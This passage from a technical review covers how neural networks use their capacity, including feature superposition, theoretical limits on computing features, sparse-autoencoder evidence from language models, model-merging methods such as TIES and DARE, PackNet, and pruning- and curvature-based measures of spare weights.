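where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps of each feature with the other four add up to 1.5, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed that total. This kind of capacity describes how features share a space, unlike the storage capacity in bits per parameter.

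Scherlis and colleagues show how training should divide the total capacity among features. At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't lower the loss, so a little extra capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that has only part of a dimension. Some features are important enough to get a whole dimension, while others are too unimportant to get any capacity.

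They worked out the shares exactly for a toy network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The result depends on each feature's importance, v, and on its kurtosis, k, which is higher for rarer features. For example, a feature that is zero on 10 of every 11 inputs, and otherwise equally likely to be +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 11. If all features are like this, one with importance v gets a capacity of

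C = 1.25 v/λ − 0.25

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here λ is the importance at which a feature earns a full dimension. A feature with 60 percent of that importance gets half a dimension, and one with less than 20 percent gets nothing. When a new feature is important enough to get a share, λ rises. This reduces the share of every feature that has only part of a dimension and may leave the least important ones with none. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, each feature gets either a full dimension or none, so there is no superposition.

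The cost of adding features also increases as the space gets more crowded. For m features of equal length in n dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least m(m − n)/n, counting each pair in both directions. In two dimensions, this gives:

| Features | Average capacity | Smallest total squared overlap | Added by the last feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
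| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 12 | 4.5 |

The first two features cause no interference, but each later one adds more overlap than the one before. The effect on the loss can be much smaller than the total overlap suggests, because overlap matters less between features that are rarely active, and the ReLU removes much of the error.

### Representing features and computing them

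So far, the network has only had to preserve features already in its input. Most layers also have to compute new ones. For example, a layer might combine "mentions a bridge" and "mentions San Francisco" into a feature that is active only when both are present.

Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes far more neurons than representing them. They consider a network that computes m combinations, each of two input features, where the weights determine which combinations it computes and in what order. Representing the m results takes only about log m neurons, but computing them takes on the order of m log m parameters.

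The basic argument is that any m combinations can be put in m × (m − 1) × … × 1 different orders, and each order requires different weights. Specifying one order of 1,000 combinations takes about 8,500 bits, so the weights must hold at least that many bits. The number of bits grows as m log m, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at the same rate. Adler and Shavit extend the proof to networks that make some mistakes.

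A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. With a fixed number of such layers, n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features. For n = 4,096, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, the limit is

4,096² / 12 ≈ 1.4 million features.

This is about 340 features per neuron, but the total is far smaller than the 6 × 10¹⁷ nearly perpendicular directions in the same space. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit. It computes m combinations exactly with roughly √m log m neurons, as long as at most two input features are active at a time.

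The figure of 1.4 million is not a measured limit for any real model. The constant factors could change it considerably, and the proof concerns a network design that must be able to compute any list of combinations, given suitable weights. A list that follows a regular pattern, such as all possible pairs of inputs, may take far fewer neurons because it can be described without spelling out each combination. Shi and colleagues describe a design that computes all pairs with fewer neurons than the general limit would suggest.

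Adler and Shavit conclude that there is a limit to how far pruning, rounding or training a smaller copy can shrink a network without reducing what it can compute. Shi and colleagues caution that applying this limit to a real model would require showing that the model's task meets the proof's assumptions.

The difference between neurons and weights also bears on a puzzle raised in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024). A language model's loss depends mainly on its number of weights and very little on its shape. Doubling a model's width and keeping a quarter of its layers leaves the number of weights about the same but halves the number of neurons. If both models learn the same features, the wider one must fit twice as many into each neuron. Katta argues that this is inconsistent, because the features are equally sparse in both models and sparsity determines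 how tightly they can be packed. However, the argument assumes that both models pack features as tightly as possible. If the number of weights limits what they can compute, both could learn the same features without either reaching the limit on how many it can represent.

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. In an early version, the network seemed to do better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. A later study traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the task, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network handled half of the features and ignored the others.

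Penalizing large errors more heavily made the network spread its errors over all 100 features. With a fourth-power loss, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The outputs were too weak, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. Whether a network computes in superposition can therefore depend on how training penalizes errors as well as on how many neurons the network has.

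### Evidence from language models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so researchers estimate them. A common method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the layer's output.

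About 65 percent of that dictionary was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million directions in use. The unused entries result from a fault in training the autoencoder and are not evidence of unused capacity in Claude. Many of the active directions had recognizable meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and changing their strength altered the model's output in corresponding ways. Templeton and colleagues considered their set of features incomplete.

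The 12 million directions are not a count of the model's features because, as Shi and colleagues explain, an autoencoder can split one feature into several or merge separate ones. Autoencoders whose directions have barely moved from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Even a feature that can be read from a layer may play no part in the model's later calculations. There is good evidence that language models represent many sparse features, but the number per neuron remains unknown.

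In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for signs of superposition in how a model's loss changes with its width. When superposition is weak in their toy model, the model represents only the most frequent features, and the loss comes mainly from those it leaves out. When superposition is strong, the model represents all the features with overlaps, and the loss comes mainly from interference. Squared overlaps between random directions in a model of width n average 1/n, so in the strong case the loss should fall in inverse proportion to the width.

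Liu and colleagues concluded that four families of open language models are in strong superposition. The part of the loss that depends on width was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. At that rate, doubling the width cuts this part of the loss by about 47 percent.

Shi and colleagues dispute how much this shows. The analysis treats each token as a feature and examines the matrix that converts the model's final output into a score for every possible next token. Overlap is unavoidable there because the vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the model has at most a few thousand dimensions. The analysis did not measure the intermediate layers, where most of the computation happens. Something other than interference might also produce a similar relation between width and loss.

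### From partial to full representation

*Emergent Phases of Superposition*, published in September 2026 by Guo, Liu and Gore, examines what happens between these two cases. They trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues at different widths, with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which an average of 50 were active per input. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with clear directions and one with almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width increased, the group with clear directions grew until it included every feature.

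The critical width at which this happens grows roughly as E log(m/E), where E is the average number of active features and m is the total. With E = 50 and m = 10,000, the expression is about 265, ignoring a constant factor. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from missing features and changes little as the network gets wider. Above it, the loss falls approximately in inverse proportion to the width. If features differ in frequency, the rarest are the last to get a direction.

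At every reported width, the network represented more features than it had dimensions, even when it left many features out. As width increased, the network first added missing features and then reduced interference among all of them. It had no group of unused dimensions at any of these widths.

Evidence that language models make the same transition is limited. Guo and colleagues cite an April 2026 study that trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. In models below a critical width of the same form, the loss stopped falling at a level that the study attributed to discarded features. Guo and colleagues did not test their predictions in language models, and they assumed that each feature has a single direction. Shi and colleagues note that some features in language models seem to need more than one, such as days of the week, which can form a circle.

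### Quiet neurons and useless connections

Under superposition, a neuron that almost always outputs zero can still be essential. Suppose feature 1 in the pentagon points along the first neuron's axis. The second neuron then outputs zero unless one of the other four features is active. If each feature is active on one input in 1,000, the second neuron outputs zero on 99.6 percent of inputs. But without it, features 2 and 5 can't be distinguished, because both produce 0.309 on the first neuron, and neither can features 3 and 4, which both produce −0.809.

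A neuron that responds to many features doesn't show that the network is full either. In a layer with two neurons, two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes will each activate both neurons, even though the features don't interfere and there is room for both. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which random starting weights led several features to share a neuron even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Nobody has measured how much of the sharing in real models comes from a shortage of dimensions.

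Useless connections between features can be equally misleading. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when features overlap, so do the connections between them. One of their networks compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them, using a matrix of 2,000 weights. Those weights determine 10,000 connections, one from each input feature to each output feature, so the network cannot set them all independently. Some of the connections are by-products of others and do nothing to lower the loss. When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the useful connections were similar in both, but the by-products differed.

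Olah and colleagues present these results as preliminary. The results suggest that a network can contain many useless connections without having any useless weights. The weights behind a useless connection also support useful ones, so nobody can simply delete that connection or reuse it for something else.

A network in superposition may still be able to take on new features with little added interference. In Guo and colleagues' formula for wide networks, the total error from interference is proportional to E² log(m/E) divided by the width, where m is the number of features and E is the number active at once. Doubling both m and E would quadruple this error. But if a network has 10,000 features, 50 of them active at a time, adding one that is active on one input in 1,000 would raise the error by less than 0.01 percent. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that all features are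 equally frequent. A rare feature causes little interference because it is usually absent, but when the network reads that feature, other active features still interfere. That helps explain why training tends to leave rare features out of narrow networks, even though they would do little harm to the rest.

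## What merging several models into one shows

A network in superposition can sometimes take on a new feature with little interference. Merging tests whether the same holds for whole skills. Engineers fine-tune copies of one model on different tasks, then combine their weights into a single model without further training. The merged model often keeps much of what each copy learned. This is good evidence about the changes fine-tuning makes, but weaker evidence about how much of the original model is unused.

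### Task vectors

A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.502, the entry for that weight is 0.002. Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds several task vectors to the original model at once:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

Here λ is a scaling factor that engineers usually choose by trying several values. Averaging the weights of N fine-tuned models is the same as setting λ to 1/N.

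Merging normally works only if the models start from the same base. Two networks trained separately may learn similar functions but have their neurons in a different order, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons. Fine-tuned copies of one model share its pretraining, so their neurons still correspond.

Suppose a model has two weights, 1.0 and 0.5. Fine-tuning on task A moves them to 1.2 and 0.8, and fine-tuning on task B moves them to 1.2 and 0.2. The task vectors are (0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.3). Averaging the two models gives weights of 1.2 and 0.5. The first weight keeps the value both tasks gave it, but the second is back at its original value, so the merged model loses both tasks' changes to it. Adding the task vectors in full (λ = 1) moves the first weight too far, to 1.4, and no value of λ moves the second, because its changes add up to zero. A network trained on both tasks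 together might avoid the conflict by changing other weights.

### Conflicting changes

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, reduce such conflicts in three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep the largest 20 percent of the changes and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the models and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, and leave out the others.

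They then scale the result and add it to the base weights. Across eleven tasks, models that kept only the largest 20 percent of their changes, as in the first step, did about as well as models that kept them all.

The other steps favor one task over another. If task B's change to the second weight in the example were −0.1 instead of −0.3, averaging would give +0.1. TIES would give +0.3, the full change for task A, but that would put the weight farther from its value for task B than leaving it unchanged would.

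Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even between two models, and more as they added models. If each model's largest changes fell on random weights with random signs, we estimate that merging two models would create conflicts in about 2 percent of weights, and merging eleven would create them in about 46 percent. Some conflicts are probably harmless, because the researchers also found them between models trained on the same task, which need the same behavior.

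The table shows average scores for a language model (T5-Large) and two image classifiers (the ViT models). Every merging method except simple averaging had its settings tuned on held-out examples.

| Method | T5-Large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all the tasks | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Simple averaging | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
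| Task arithmetic | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

A single network trained on all the tasks did nearly as well as the separate models, so it had enough capacity for every task. But even the best merging method scored 8 to 17 points below the separate models. That loss must come from how merging combines the models' weight changes, so a failed merge doesn't show that a network is full.

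### Dropping most of a task vector

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, a method that discards changes at random. It sets a share p of the entries in a task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If it drops 90 percent of the changes, it makes the remaining ones ten times as large.

This works because a neuron adds up many small contributions. Suppose fine-tuning changes 10,000 of the weights leading into a neuron, and each change adds 0.001 to the neuron's sum, or 10 in total. After DARE drops 90 percent of the changes and enlarges the rest, the total is still about 10, with a typical error of 0.3. If DARE drops 99 percent, the typical error is 1. If the same total came from 100 changes of 0.1 each, dropping 90 percent would cause a typical error of 3. Real changes partly cancel one another, so the error can be larger relative to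 their total, but it may still be small compared with what the base weights contribute.

In 2023, Yu and colleagues found that they could drop 90 percent of the changes fine-tuning had made to the weights of most models they tested, with little loss in performance. WizardMath-70B, which was fine-tuned for mathematics, still did well on the school problems in GSM8K after losing 99 percent of its changes, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed after losing the same share. Larger models may tolerate more dropping because they have more unused capacity. Based on the calculation above, another possible reason is that their layers are wider, so random errors average out over more weights.

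The rescaling is essential. With 90 percent of the changes in WizardMath-7B dropped, the similarity between the model's internal activations and the original ones was about 0.68 without rescaling and over 0.95 with it. Keeping the largest changes usually worked worse than keeping random ones, especially at high drop rates, because small changes also add up.

DARE works only if the changes to the weights are small, and most were below 0.002 in the models where it succeeded. The researchers also calculated a task vector for WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model, by subtracting the weights of Llama 2 instead of those of Code Llama, the model it was fine-tuned from. Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, so many of the changes were larger than 0.01. Dropping 10 percent of the changes cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.4 percent to zero.

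Dropping changes does little to prevent conflicts in a merge, because DARE rescales the changes it keeps. This preserves each task vector's average effect, including its effect on other tasks, even though only 1 percent of weights keep changes from both of two task vectors when DARE drops 90 percent of each. When Yu and colleagues merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, the result scored 66.3 percent on GSM8K both with and without DARE, slightly above the mathematics model's 64.2 percent. Adding a programming model lowered the score to 58.5 percent without DARE and 56.5 percent with it.

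### Redundant changes and the base weights

When DARE drops a change, the weight returns to its pretrained value, not zero, so a model that has lost 99 percent of its task vector still has all of its base weights. The model's tolerance for this loss therefore shows only that fine-tuning can reach the same behavior with far fewer changes. This fits the finding that low-rank updates are often sufficient for fine-tuning.

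To test the base weights, Yu and colleagues randomly deleted 10 percent of the full weights of fine-tuned models. WizardMath-13B's score on GSM8K fell from 64.2 percent to 0.4 percent, and WizardLM-13B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 67.2 to 8.6. They concluded that the knowledge is in the pretrained weights and that fine-tuning mainly makes it available.

The collapse shows that the base weights matter collectively, but not that each one is necessary. Deleting weights at random causes errors in proportion to the weights' size, and full weights are much larger than the changes from fine-tuning. In the pruning experiments, careful selection with Wanda made it possible to delete half of a large model's weights without a similar collapse. Yu and colleagues report similar damage when they deleted the smallest weights first. This is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding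 that OPT-175B kept its accuracy after losing its smallest 10 percent, although tests that require written solutions or working code may detect more damage.

### Merging and model size

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, 2024) ran 384 merging experiments on Google's PaLM-2 models, with 1 to 64 billion weights. Each expert they merged was a model fine-tuned for one of eight kinds of task, such as summarization or sentiment analysis. Half of the experts started from plain PaLM-2 and half from a version the researchers had first trained to follow instructions. The table shows how well models merged by task arithmetic did on the experts' own tasks. A score of 1 means the merged model did as well as the separate experts.

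| Starting model | Experts merged | 1B | 8B | 24B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Plain | 8 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Instruction-trained | 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-trained | 8 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Larger models merged better, but instruction training mattered more than size. With eight experts, the instruction-trained model with 1 billion weights scored 0.86, while the plain model with 64 billion scored 0.67. Instruction training adds no weights, so the number of weights cannot explain this difference. Part of it may come from abilities the instruction-trained model had before fine-tuning. Even if merging canceled every change from fine-tuning, that model would still do fairly well on many of the tasks.

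Joint training again did much better than merging, so even the smallest model could hold much more than merging put into it. A plain model with 1 billion weights trained on all eight kinds of task scored 0.87, while the merged model scored 0.39.

The choice of merging method hardly mattered for the largest instruction-trained models. With eight experts, all four methods scored 0.93. Yadav and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that large models have far more weights than they need to learn from the limited fine-tuning data, so conflicts matter less. The four methods would also give similar results if the task vectors were small and the loss changed little around the base weights.

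Merging can also help with tasks the experts weren't trained on. In the 64-billion-parameter instruction-trained models, merging eight experts raised performance on such tasks to 1.09 times the base model's, compared with 1.05 for joint training. Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, found that merging more models tended to improve results on new tasks but worsen them on the original ones. Yadav and colleagues think that averaging cancels some of the noise that fine-tuning adds to each expert. That would improve a model without using any spare capacity.

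### What a lower loss after merging means

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, evaluated 10,866 merged models, most of them based on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They trained experts in nine areas of mathematics, science and programming and merged between one and nine at a time. The average loss followed the formula

loss = L(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

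where N is the number of weights, k is the number of experts, and b is a small constant. L(N) is the loss that the merged model approaches as k grows, and A(N) determines how much extra loss remains when k is small.

The extra loss falls as experts are added because merging averages their task vectors. The squared distance between the average of k randomly chosen task vectors and the average of all possible ones shrinks as 1/k. The extra loss is roughly proportional to this squared distance, so it also shrinks as 1/k. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first few experts, with about 85 percent reached at five and 90 percent at six.

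With nine experts, the loss was 0.739 for the model with 0.5 billion weights and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion, a difference of 42 percent. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that larger models are easier to merge. However, the gap was already there before merging:

| | 0.5B | 32B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.816 | 0.493 | 40% |
| Nine experts | 0.739 | 0.430 | 42% |
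| Reduction from merging | 0.077 | 0.063 | |

Merging lowered the loss by slightly less in the larger model, but by a larger percentage (12.8 percent against 9.5 percent). The theory behind the formula is a reason for the same caution, because L(N) includes the base model's own loss. A better base model therefore lowers the loss after merging even if merging is no easier.

A(N) is a better guide to how much performance suffers when experts are combined, and in most areas it barely depends on model size. According to the fitted curves for simple averaging, making the model 64 times larger reduces A(N) by about 43 percent for programming, but by at most 11 percent in the other eight areas. If larger models had much more room to keep the experts' changes apart, we might expect a clearer decline. But A(N) depends on how much the task vectors differ and on the curvature of the loss, so it doesn't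 measure the number of free weights either.

The improvement with more experts may come partly from a better chance of including the right one. Each loss is an average over different choices of experts, so the figures for one expert include, for example, a biology expert tested on algebra. All nine experts also learned from solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1, so their task vectors may have had much in common.

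### A limit on the number of experts

In Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, the limit on merging comes from the similarity between experts. The analysis covers LoRA adapters and treats their weights as random numbers with variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two adapters. If n adapters have equal shares in the merge, the variance of the merged weights is

variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

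However many adapters engineers add, the variance cannot fall below σ²ρ. If each adapter must reduce the variance by at least Δ to be worth including, the paper's limit is

n ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ.

With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.02, this allows up to 40 adapters. The limit is loose, because by the variance formula the seventh adapter reduces the variance by only 0.019, which is less than Δ. The limit also depends on Δ, which the person merging the adapters chooses, but not on the size of the base model or the number of its unused weights. It concerns how much another similar expert adds to an average, so it does not show how many skills a network can hold.

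Wang and colleagues merged 2 to 10 adapters for a model with about 2 billion weights, using two methods that search for good combinations. Performance mostly leveled off rather than collapsing as they merged more adapters. With one method, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 11.8 percent with two adapters to 15.8 percent with four, and was 15.4 percent with ten. Most differences beyond four adapters were about a percentage point or less, similar to the variation between repeated runs. With the other method, the score on a test of recognizing emotions was still rising at ten.

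They also found that adapters for physics, chemistry and biology changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, and suggest that this reduces interference. This is weak evidence of unused capacity, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and because two perpendicular changes can both disrupt something the base model already does.

### Freeing weights and training them on new tasks

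Merging adds changes to weights that the base model may already need. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, took a more direct approach, which first frees some weights and then fills them:

1. Train a network on the first task.
2. Delete the smallest 50 or 75 percent of the weights in each layer, and retrain the rest briefly.
3. Freeze the remaining weights.
4. Train the deleted weights on the next task. The network can use the frozen weights but cannot change them.
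5. Delete most of the newly trained weights, retrain and freeze the others, and repeat.

The experiment used a version of the image classifier VGG-16 with about 134 million weights, much larger than the network in the lottery ticket experiments. It first learned to sort the ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, then to identify birds, cars and flowers. The table shows the error rates when the first round of pruning freed 50 or 75 percent of the weights. Each later round freed 75 percent of the newly trained weights.

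| Task | Separate networks | PackNet, 50% freed | PackNet, 75% freed | Only a new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 29.3% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 22.6% | 25.7% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| Cars | 14.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% | 56.4% |
| Flowers | 8.7% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 20.5% |

One network could handle four tasks, with error rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than those of four separate networks. Freeing more weights at the start made performance worse on ImageNet and better on the later tasks. The new weights also helped, since a new output layer alone gave much higher error rates.

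With 50 percent of the weights freed at the start, the first task keeps 67 million. The second keeps about 17 million, the third 13 million and the fourth 9 million, which leaves about 28 million free. Later tasks did worse even though free weights remained. The error rate for cars was 16.0 percent when they were the first task added, 18.3 percent when they were second and 19.9 percent when they were third.

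The number of tasks doesn't show how many unrelated skills would fit, because all four tasks involve recognizing objects in photographs, and the later ones could reuse much of what the network had learned from ImageNet. When cars were the first task added, Mallya and Lazebnik could delete 90 percent of the new weights with the error rising only from 15.8 to 17.8 percent. That left about 5 percent of the network's weights dedicated to cars.

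VGG-16 was also known to be unusually redundant, but the method worked in DenseNet-121 too, which has only 8.6 million weights. Pruning half of those weights raised the ImageNet error by 0.04 percentage points, and error rates on the three added tasks were at most 2.4 points higher than those of separate networks.

A PackNet network can perform only one of its tasks at a time. Someone has to specify which task an image belongs to, and the program then switches off all the weights added for later tasks, because they would change the results. Recording which task each weight belongs to takes up to 2 bits of storage per weight for four tasks, or about 34 megabytes in total.

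Mallya and Lazebnik also tried freeing whole filters, the image network's counterpart of neurons. The older filters can then run without input from the new ones, so the network can perform every task at once. But they could delete only about 30 percent of the filters before ImageNet accuracy dropped badly, and most of those were near the output, where they were of limited use to new tasks. With room for only one added task, the error rate for cars was 34.8 percent, compared with 14.0 percent when they freed individual weights. The network had much less room for tasks that must run at the same time than the number of deletable weights suggested.

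## Whether larger networks have proportionally more to spare

A larger network may have more spare weights than a smaller one without a larger share of its weights being spare. If the number of weights a network needs grows in proportion to its size, the share it could lose stays the same. But if a task needs 1 million weights whatever the size of the network, a network with 10 million weights could lose 90 percent of them, and one with 100 million could lose 99 percent.

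People disagree about whether the removable share of a network rises with its size. Some expect it to, often citing the lottery ticket experiments. They think a larger network mainly gives training more chances to find a good solution, which can itself stay small. Others argue that a well-trained language model uses almost all its weights, because after learning one general pattern it can still lower its loss by learning another, and it can fill any remaining capacity by memorizing more text. They suspect that networks seem highly prunable mainly when they were poorly trained or when much of the damage doesn't show up in the tests.

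Whether larger networks have proportionally more unused capacity may depend on what they are learning. The rules of arithmetic take up little capacity, while history and biology are full of details that nobody can derive from general principles. A language model could keep storing such details as it grows. A network that only has to recognize ten kinds of object may run out of useful things to learn much sooner.

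### Effective density across widths

Schoots and colleagues tested whether the number of weights an image classifier needs stays constant as the classifier gets wider. They trained networks at 0.1 to 5 times a standard width, using ten sets of random starting weights and five divisions of the data. They measured each network's effective density by pruning weights, without retraining, until accuracy fell by 5 percent. Effective density is the share of weights left at that point.

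Their simplest networks were fully connected, so each neuron received input from every neuron in the layer before. At the standard width, these networks had layers of 300 and 100 neurons. They were trained to recognize handwritten digits until the loss reached 0.2. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the number of weights and the average effective density.

| Width | Weights | Effective density | Needed weights | Removable weights |
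|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 17,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 64,000 | 62,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,000 | 151,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 | 361,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 622,000 | 1,309,000 |

At five times the standard width, the network had 7.3 times as many weights. It needed 5.4 times as many, up from about 115,000 to 622,000, and 8.7 times as many were removable, up from about 151,000 to 1.3 million. About 70 percent of the added weights were therefore removable. If the network had still needed only 115,000 weights, its effective density would have fallen to 6 percent instead of 32 percent.

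After pruning, the widest network still had more weights than the network at twice the standard width had before pruning. Much smaller networks reached the same training loss, so training had spread the widest network's solution over more weights than the task required.

Schoots and colleagues got different results with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Both kinds sorted small photographs into ten classes. Networks at five times the standard width did not fit on the available hardware. The table shows the share of weights that could be removed.

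| Network | Width 0.1 | Width 0.5 | Width 1 | Width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 29% | 49% | 57% | 61% |
| Convolutional, trained with Adam | 22% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Convolutional, trained with Adagrad | 44% | 68% | 71% | 71% |
| Residual | 45% | 47% | 47% | 46% |

In the residual networks, the share of weights that could be removed stayed about the same as width increased. Doubling the standard width raised the total number of weights from 443,000 to 886,000 and the number needed from about 235,000 to 482,000.

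The two sets of convolutional networks had the same design and differed only in whether they were trained with Adam or Adagrad, two common rules for choosing the size of each training step. Doubling the standard width raised the removable share with Adam but not with Adagrad. Part of the reason may be that the networks trained with Adam differed in accuracy before pruning, while those trained with Adagrad were about equally accurate.

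Schoots and colleagues tried to explain why wide networks use so many weights. One possibility was that weights that start small stay small and unimportant, so the removable share is fixed before training begins. This did not fit the fully connected networks, where weights that started small in the first two layers were less likely than chance to end up small, at the standard width and above. In convolutional layers, they were more likely than chance to end up small. The researchers also considered whether wide networks learn different functions or have more specialized neurons, but the evidence was inconclusive.

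Their pruning method probably overstates how many weights are needed, because a small weight can matter more than a large one. The choice of what to delete may also affect the trend. Casper and colleagues had earlier deleted neurons at random from networks of 0.25 to 4 times a standard width, and found that wider networks could lose a larger share of their neurons.

### Curvature and effective dimensionality

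Deleting weights one by one can miss spare capacity that is spread across many of them. In the first section's example, the model's two inputs are always equal, so only the sum of its two weights affects the score. Neither weight is idle, but the difference between them can change without affecting the score if their sum stays the same. Researchers can look for such combinations of weights in the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the weights.

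The Hessian is the matrix of curvatures that SparseGPT uses to choose which weights to delete. Its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₖ, are the curvatures along k perpendicular directions, where k is the number of weights. The effective dimensionality is

N = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + … + λₖ/(λₖ + z)

where z is a constant that the researcher chooses. A direction along which the loss curves much more steeply than z adds almost 1 to the total, and a nearly flat direction adds almost 0. In the model with equal inputs, suppose the inputs have an average square of 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature is then 2 along the direction that changes the sum of the weights, and 0 along the direction that preserves it. With z = 0.1, the effective dimensionality is 2/2.1, or about 0.95, so the model has two weights but uses about one dimension.

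Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, measured the effective dimensionality of progressively wider versions of ResNet-18 trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, both their effective dimensionality and their loss on new photographs fell as width increased. By this measure, the wider networks used fewer dimensions in total, not just a smaller share of their dimensions.

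Depth had a different effect from width. In a separate set of convolutional networks, wide but shallow ones had a high effective dimensionality and did poorly on new photographs. Adding layers in these networks lowered both the effective dimensionality and the loss. Two networks with the same number of weights can therefore differ considerably in effective dimensionality. Maddox and colleagues also found that they could move the weights in some directions with almost no effect on predictions, even for photographs the network had not seen in training.

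These totals may be far too low, because Maddox and colleagues computed only about 100 of the largest eigenvalues for each network, on the grounds that the rest are close to zero. Each eigenvalue adds less than 1, so the total can't be much more than 100, although the networks had roughly 100,000 to 1 million weights or more. If a million other directions each had a curvature of a thousandth of z, together they would add about 1,000. A network also seems unlikely to sort photographs into 100 classes well using only about 100 directions. The reported decline with width may therefore describe the steepest directions rather than the whole network.

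The measure also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the curvatures. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks that share a parameterization.

### The local learning coefficient

Curvature is also misleading where the loss starts out flat and then rises. If the loss is w⁴, for example, its curvature at w = 0 is zero, but w cannot move far without doing damage. The local learning coefficient accounts for this by measuring how much room there is around the trained weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that of the trained network. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

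V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient (not an eigenvalue). For a single weight with loss w², the permitted range is 2√ε wide, so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, it is 2ε^(1/4) wide and λ is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on the weight at all, λ is zero. A network with d weights that all behave like the w² case has λ = d/2, and any redundancy makes λ smaller.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this to rounding. They argue that the number of bits each weight needs, if the loss may rise by ε, is roughly

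bits per weight = (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

If ε is 1/1,024, a network without redundancy needs 5 bits per weight, and one in which λ is a tenth of d needs 1 bit. By this formula, larger networks have proportionally more to spare if λ/d falls as d grows. The formula comes from an informal comparison of volumes, which doesn't establish that every rounded network falls inside the permitted region.

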